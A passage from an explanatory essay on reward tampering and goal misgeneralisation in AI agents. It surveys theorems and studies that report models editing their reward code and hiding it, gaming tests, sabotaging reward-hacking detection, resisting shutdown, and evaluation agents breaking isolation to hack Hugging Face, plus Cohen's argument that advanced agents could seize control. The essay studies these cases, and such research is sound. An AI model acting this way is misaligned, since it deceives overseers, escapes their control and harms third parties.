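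Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan proved an extension in 2025 for sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

### Achieving many goals

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal instead. Another version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), gives the full proof. Here the agent's actions change the environment's state, so the result covers the setting in which tampering can occur.

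The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. One sequence might be cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

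The theorem states that an observer can estimate every transition probability from such an agent's choices. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.037 at depth 401. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

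The proof again relies on finding a switching point. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 10 times, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The robot succeeds if it goes left first and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it goes right first and the door opens more than $k$ times. For $k = 6$, going left succeeds with probability 0.35. For $k = 7$, it succeeds with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent switches from right to left at 7. An observer who sees only the robot's first move for each $k$ can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. If the robot only has to achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate is less precise.

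The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

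These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the recovery method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model still develops a model, so the support for that claim comes from the proof.

### What the theorems imply about architecture

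Both theorems start from the agent's policy, not its internal design, so they would apply equally to a planner, a trial-and-error learner or a language model that met their conditions. An engineer therefore can't assume that a system built without a world model is ignorant of a route to reward.

However, the theorems show that an agent has "learned a model" only in the weak sense that an observer could calculate the model from the agent's choices. A giant table listing the right first move for every goal would meet this standard, because it would have the same switching points as a planner. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that the proof doesn't show what an agent uses its model for, or whether it uses it to plan.

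There is some direct evidence that a predictor can form a model and use it. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which researchers trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new board, even for positions unlike any in training. Othello is a small, fully specified game, but the network developed this representation without ever receiving a reward for winning.

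An agent can also achieve many goals with less knowledge than it would need to cope with many shifts. Suppose a cleaning robot knows that mopping is followed by a clean floor and a clean camera image. It can plan without knowing whether the floor affects the image or the two just change together. Not knowing this would matter if someone replaced the camera, but it may not prevent tampering, because the robot only needs to know that taping a photograph over the lens is followed by a clean image.

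*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) finds a related limit on what can be inferred from an agent's choices. They can reveal what would follow each action, but in general not what would have followed a different action on the same occasion. The definition of an ICI uses a nested counterfactual of the latter kind, so the recovered model may not be enough to establish whether the agent has an ICI.

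### Narrow and short-sighted systems

An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need a model of this kind. *General agents contain world models* proves that even a perfect agent of this type reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. Its choice is the same whether two actions work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1.

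MONA trains an agent without giving it credit for later steps, so the theorem provides no reason to expect this training to teach the agent about distant consequences. But the language models in the MONA experiments had already been pretrained and may have learned about such consequences then.

Nayebi extends the 2025 theorem to agents that do well only on average over a set of test goals and may choose at random. The error in the recovered model has one part that shrinks as the goals get longer and another that grows in proportion to average regret. The result covers only what the test goals depend on. If developers test the cleaning robot on floors but never on goals that involve its camera, it could get a perfect score without knowing what tape on the lens does.

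*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Some limit of this kind is necessary. In the door example, a robot that chose left or right at random and then did its best would succeed half the time for every $k$. That is always at least half the best possible chance, but its first move would reveal nothing about the door. The result also requires far fewer goals than all those up to a given depth, so a less general agent can meet the conditions.

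These extensions make the theorems apply to more realistic agents, but no version applies to a system merely because it does one job well. A narrow system may know nothing about a route to reward that its diagram correctly shows, in which case it could exploit that route only unknowingly.

### Knowing a route and wanting to use it

Richens and Everitt point out that an agent could use one causal model to pursue any goal defined over the same variables. Knowing that a tile changes its reward function would help an agent avoid the tile as much as use it. The TI-ignoring agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds can predict exactly what the reward tiles do but gains nothing by stepping on them. The theorems therefore concern whether a capable agent could find a way to tamper, while its objective determines whether it would benefit from doing so.

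The same knowledge could help designers, because several remedies in earlier sections, such as path-specific objectives, need a causal model that designers may not have. Richens and Everitt suggest extracting it from a capable agent. But the method has to query the agent about each transition probability, and even the tiny environment in the 2025 experiment has $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ of them. Nobody could even list the states for a language model that works with people and websites.

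### What behaviour in one environment reveals

Both theorems assume that an observer has evidence of the system's behaviour under every shift or for a carefully chosen set of goals. Developers usually see a system in far fewer situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what developers can infer from a system's behaviour in one environment. It assumes that the system maximises a known utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where developers observe it.

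Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Developers deploy it to patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two internal models fit everything the developers have seen but predict different outcomes for these new patients. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under each model.

| Patients | Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
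|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Taking the second drug | First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Taking the second drug | Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. More data on the original patients wouldn't help, because both models predict the same data.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when developers can rule out a decision. In this example, 40% of the original patients already had healthy blood pressure, and the developers know how each treatment worked for them. For the other 60%, the developers have to allow for the worst result from one treatment and the best from the other. Patients who had healthy blood pressure and did well made up 40% of all patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. This 20-point gap is smaller than the 60% of patients whose results are uncertain, so the developers can't rule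 out either treatment. If healthy blood pressure had been more common, the same gap might have been enough to rule one out.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Their results apply to any architecture whose behaviour a causal model can represent, so a planner would be as hard to predict from behaviour alone as a trained network. However, a planner's designers could remove the ambiguity by inspecting its model directly.

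Likewise, developers who have watched the cleaning robot only in rooms where it couldn't reach the camera can't tell from its behaviour what it expects to happen if it covers the lens. They may not know its objective either, though Bellot and colleagues assume they do when deriving their limits.

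## Do trained systems pursue the objective drawn in the diagram?

An analyst who draws reward as the utility node predicts that the trained system will act to get reward. Training doesn't guarantee this. It favours policies that earned reward in the situations it covered, and a policy can earn reward there while pursuing something else that happened to coincide with reward.

Researchers call a system outer aligned if its training objective rewards what the designers want, and inner aligned if the system pursues that objective once trained. In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues say they focus "solely on outer alignment". They show which objectives would give a system a reason to tamper, but not which objective a system will learn in training.

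The theorems still apply to whatever objective the system has acquired. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an incentive to block human override depends on the goal the system actually learned, whether or not anyone intended that goal. An engineer who draws the wrong utility node may therefore judge a variable safe when the system gains by controlling it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

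Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. It can happen even if the reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward comes from collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

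*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent didn't seek out the coin. It got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the study's baseline agent, and this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

A correct diagram of the game can still fail to predict this. The diagram admits a response incentive on the coin's position because the agent can see the coin and the coin determines the reward. But in the training levels, always running right works as well as looking for the coin. At least one optimal policy therefore ignores the coin's position, so the model of those levels has no response incentive on it. Once the coin moves, running right is no longer optimal, so theorems about optimal policies don't describe the agent.

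More varied training can help an agent learn the intended goal rather than a substitute. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that if coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that concentrating training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result can also reduce the problem. These methods help only if the intended goal and its substitute favor different actions in some of the training situations.

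Making the agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with a flawed reward model. A more accurate model of how the world responds to actions would make this planner better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### How training history affects the goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects what it pursues. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two targets in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairings of objects, putting both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

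Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but most agents were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. In 89.73% of pairings, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer brought reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second target. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences. As in the MONA loan experiment, a diagram of the last stage alone would not show this.

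Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, which fits a known tendency of convolutional neural networks, the type of network the agents used. This suggests that architecture can affect which goal a system learns even when the environment and reward stay the same. But Brown and Young didn't compare architectures, and they used very simple mazes.

In CoinRun, the agent learned to pursue a place instead of the intended goal. An agent could also learn to pursue the reward signal itself, since the signal accompanies success throughout training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore treats reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have long disputed whether training is likely to produce an agent that seeks the signal.

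### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one, because reward changes the agent during training but need not become the agent's goal.

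Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens whatever led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot has never considered the button, it has no button-seeking tendency for training to strengthen.

The robot might later learn what the button does. Turner thinks a robot that already cares about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. A current-reward-function agent reasons the same way when it rejects futures that its present reward function scores badly.

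Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red thing around it, training favours robots that head for red things just as strongly as robots that pursue reward. We therefore can't tell from an agent's high reward during training which of the two it is pursuing.

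He also rejects the argument from convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. These guarantees, like those for Q-learning, require the agent to try every action in every situation. A real robot that tried to do this would soon destroy itself, possibly before it discovered the most rewarding form of tampering.

An important exception to his argument is a robot that hits the button by accident early in training, because reward will then make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands its effects. Africa and Ting's self-grading models fit this exception, because they could give themselves a high grade at any time and soon did so by chance.

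### Cohen's argument that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of agent, one that learns a model of the world, uses its observations as evidence about its goal, and plans far ahead.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the problem with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The designers want the agent to believe that reward comes from the state of the world, but the agent's experience is equally consistent with reward coming from whatever number the camera reads.

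The agent can test this by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box normally shows 0.6 and the agent loses one step's reward by running the test. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on every later step. The table shows when the test is worthwhile.

| Probability the agent gives to the camera explanation | Later steps it plans for | Expected gain from testing | Cost | Does it test? |
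|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| 1% | 10 | 0.04 | 0.6 | No |

If the agent runs the test, it receives a reward of 1, because the reward comes from the camera. Any later observation that might correct the agent has to arrive through the same kind of channel. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the belief that the designers wanted the signal itself.

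This is observation tampering, and it follows the path from action to sensor to reward in Everitt and colleagues' diagram. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent can generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
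3. It has no large built-in bias against the explanation that refers to the physical signal.
4. Testing the two explanations is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument shows that an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent has a reason to intervene in its reward. Cohen uses the last two to conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent could take control of the world to protect its reward, and that people couldn't stop it. One can accept that the agent has a reason to intervene without accepting that it could take control.

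### The premises on which they differ

Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model. He expects its main lessons to hold more widely, but accepts that the choice of algorithm may affect what an agent comes to value. Cohen's agent does plan, and it keeps learning while it acts.

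They also disagree about whether an agent can earn a lot of reward without trying to. Cohen imagines an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, it has to notice what raises the score and then do more of it. He argues that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward. He makes an exception for a system that only plays chess, since it can win simply by trying to win at chess.

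The video-game argument shows that a flexible agent needs to treat some observations as evidence about success, but not that it will want to alter them. A person can try hard to beat a high score without wanting to paint a larger number on the screen. To conclude that an agent seeking a score will tamper with it, Cohen needs his third assumption, that the agent seriously considers the physical signal as a candidate for its goal.

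Turner in effect denies that assumption. He expects the robot to care about rubbish before it considers the signal, which would bias it heavily towards the explanation the designers intended. Cohen thinks such a bias would be a kind of dogmatism that makes an agent less capable. He says the same of goal misgeneralisation, arguing that an open-minded CoinRun agent would try both the coin and the end of the level and learn from the result. But he acknowledges that an agent can't learn this way if it no longer receives reward after training.

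Another dispute is whether human behaviour is evidence about how trained agents would behave. Turner thinks people learn their values through reinforcement, yet he points out that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their brain's reward system. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives, so their behaviour reveals little about agents trained only by reinforcement. That reply weakens the analogy, but it doesn't establish what such agents would pursue.

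A planner need not consult the true reward when it makes a plan. *Reward Function Design* explains that actor-critic systems generally judge possible plans with a learned estimate of value. Training brings this estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but it can be wrong in new ones. The estimate may therefore undervalue a novel plan to tamper, even if the plan would bring enormous reward. This gives some support to Turner's view, even for agents that plan.

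Pretrained language models complicate his argument because they learn about reward, tampering and reinforcement learning from text before they are trained with reward. Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, withdraws his earlier claim that agents won't think about reward until their other values have formed. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

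### Gaming the task or seeking the reward

Much of the confusion about language models comes from the term "reward hacking". Turner divides it into reward optimisation, where a system tries to increase the signal for its own sake, and specification gaming, where it finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task. He thinks almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, as when a model writes a program that returns the expected test answers.

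The boundary isn't always clear. A commenter under Turner's post mentions a model that was asked to make a function run quickly and changed the timer instead. Another commenter suggests classifying such cases by where the model intervened on the causal chain from action to reward, and would treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. In the terms used here, changing the timer would then be observation tampering.

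A system's output alone doesn't show why the system produced it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that we can't tell whether a model is exploiting a flawed reward without knowing what reward it was trained on. The post says that training on documents about reward hacking can also make a model game its tasks. It speculates that even correct rewards could teach a model to be persistent in a way that later leads it to game tasks. Models trained in either way would behave as the incentive explanation predicts, but for a different reason.

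### Early evidence of reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that learns minor forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained Anthropic models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious flaws. An early task rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one let the model alter a checklist to conceal unfinished work. In the final test, which was never used in training, the model could edit a mock version of the code that calculated its reward.

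The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also changed the tests in a way that would hide the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner's follow-up gives a lower count of reward edits for the trained model, 8 in about 33,000 trials.

This was reward function tampering, and a diagram that included the model's access to the code would have shown the path from action to reward function to reward. But that path doesn't explain the result very well, because an agent that maximised the reward in the diagram would have tampered in nearly every trial. The model had also never been rewarded for this particular edit, so it must have generalised from the earlier tasks.

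Turner counts the low rate as evidence for his view, but this evidence is weak because the models may not have noticed the opportunity or understood what they could gain from it. The result still shows that earlier training can make tampering more likely on a path that training never rewarded.

### Reward hacking in production training

In a later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's production training that were known to allow such cheating. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the problems.

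Its behaviour also worsened in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It also reasoned about hiding its goals and cooperated with imaginary attackers.

The cheating is mostly gaming, although interfering with how the tests report their results comes close to tampering. A diagram would have shown that the model's code could affect its reward through the test results. The incentive explanation fits well here, because the model got more reward by cheating and learned to do it.

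It fits the sabotage much less well, since sabotage earned no reward in training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the sabotage. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The instruction did not change the tests, the reward, the opportunities to cheat, or the arrows between them. It apparently changed what the model learned about itself from being rewarded for cheating.

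### Cheating in evaluations

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that gaming can depend on what information a model has about its scoring. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger and more varied set. The model could generally see how the scoring worked on the first set.

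When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted a solution of this kind, it answered no. So the model could distinguish the score from the user's intention, but it still cheated. In June 2026, METR also reported cheating by a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cases METR described in 2025 range from gaming a flawed score to altering the measurements behind it. A diagram with arrows from the model's actions to the scoring software would have shown the opportunity. The results are consistent with these models pursuing high scores, but also with a narrower goal. In a reply to Turner's follow-up, one commenter suggests that models like o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to passing the tests than to doing what the user intended. Such a model might tamper with tests but not try to overwrite a reward number in its training computer.

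The commenter expects this weaker goal to create many of the same dangers as reward-seeking. Others in the discussion disagree about whether the distinction matters. It would at least change the remedy, because protecting the reward signal from interference would be a high priority if a model pursued the signal itself, but would do little about a model that games the task.

### The Hugging Face incident

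In the most serious case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and, in findings published in August, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

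If that judgement is right, the agents were trying to learn about the scorer rather than change it, so the attack was neither reward function tampering nor ordinary gaming of a flawed score. Everitt and colleagues describe this kind of incentive in their tampering paper. When an observation can affect an agent's reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else, in this case the scoring rule.

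A diagram of the evaluation as its designers intended it would probably not have shown the route, because in that diagram an agent's actions have no effect on outside companies or on the other agents. A cautious analyst could have added a hidden node for the scoring rule and seen that information about it would be valuable. But to find the incentive to break in, the analyst would also have needed to draw arrows for connections that the isolation was supposed to prevent.

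The incident is consistent with Cohen's claim that capable agents will investigate what determines their success, but it doesn't settle his dispute with Turner. The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake, or they may have treated the scorer as the best available description of the task. Either motive would give them a reason to find out how the scorer works, so we can't tell from the attack alone which one they had.

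### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would interfere with their own shutdown. Each model worked on a series of simple maths problems and was told partway through that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. The model had enough control over the computer to prevent the shutdown.

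In an early version of the experiment, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. Their paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, later reported that several other models interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, one of them in up to 97% of runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, offered another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had two conflicting instructions, to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, and the prompt didn't make clear which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

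This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, because a clearer instruction should not remove such a drive so easily. It doesn't rule out an instrumental incentive. A model whose only objective is to finish the problems has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish them once the computer is off. An analyst who drew the number of completed problems as the utility in Carey and Everitt's shutdown diagram would have seen this incentive in advance.

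But that utility can't be the whole explanation either, because the instruction to allow shutdown greatly reduced o3's interference without changing how many problems the model could solve by staying on. A better diagram would give the model some utility for following instructions, with an arrow from the wording of the prompt. Shutdown resistance would then depend on how the model weighs the two instructions, which the diagram's arrows don't show.

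The ambiguity explanation is also incomplete. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions usually reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put the instructions that are supposed to have the most authority. If models followed the instruction with the highest authority, they should have been more likely to obey it there.
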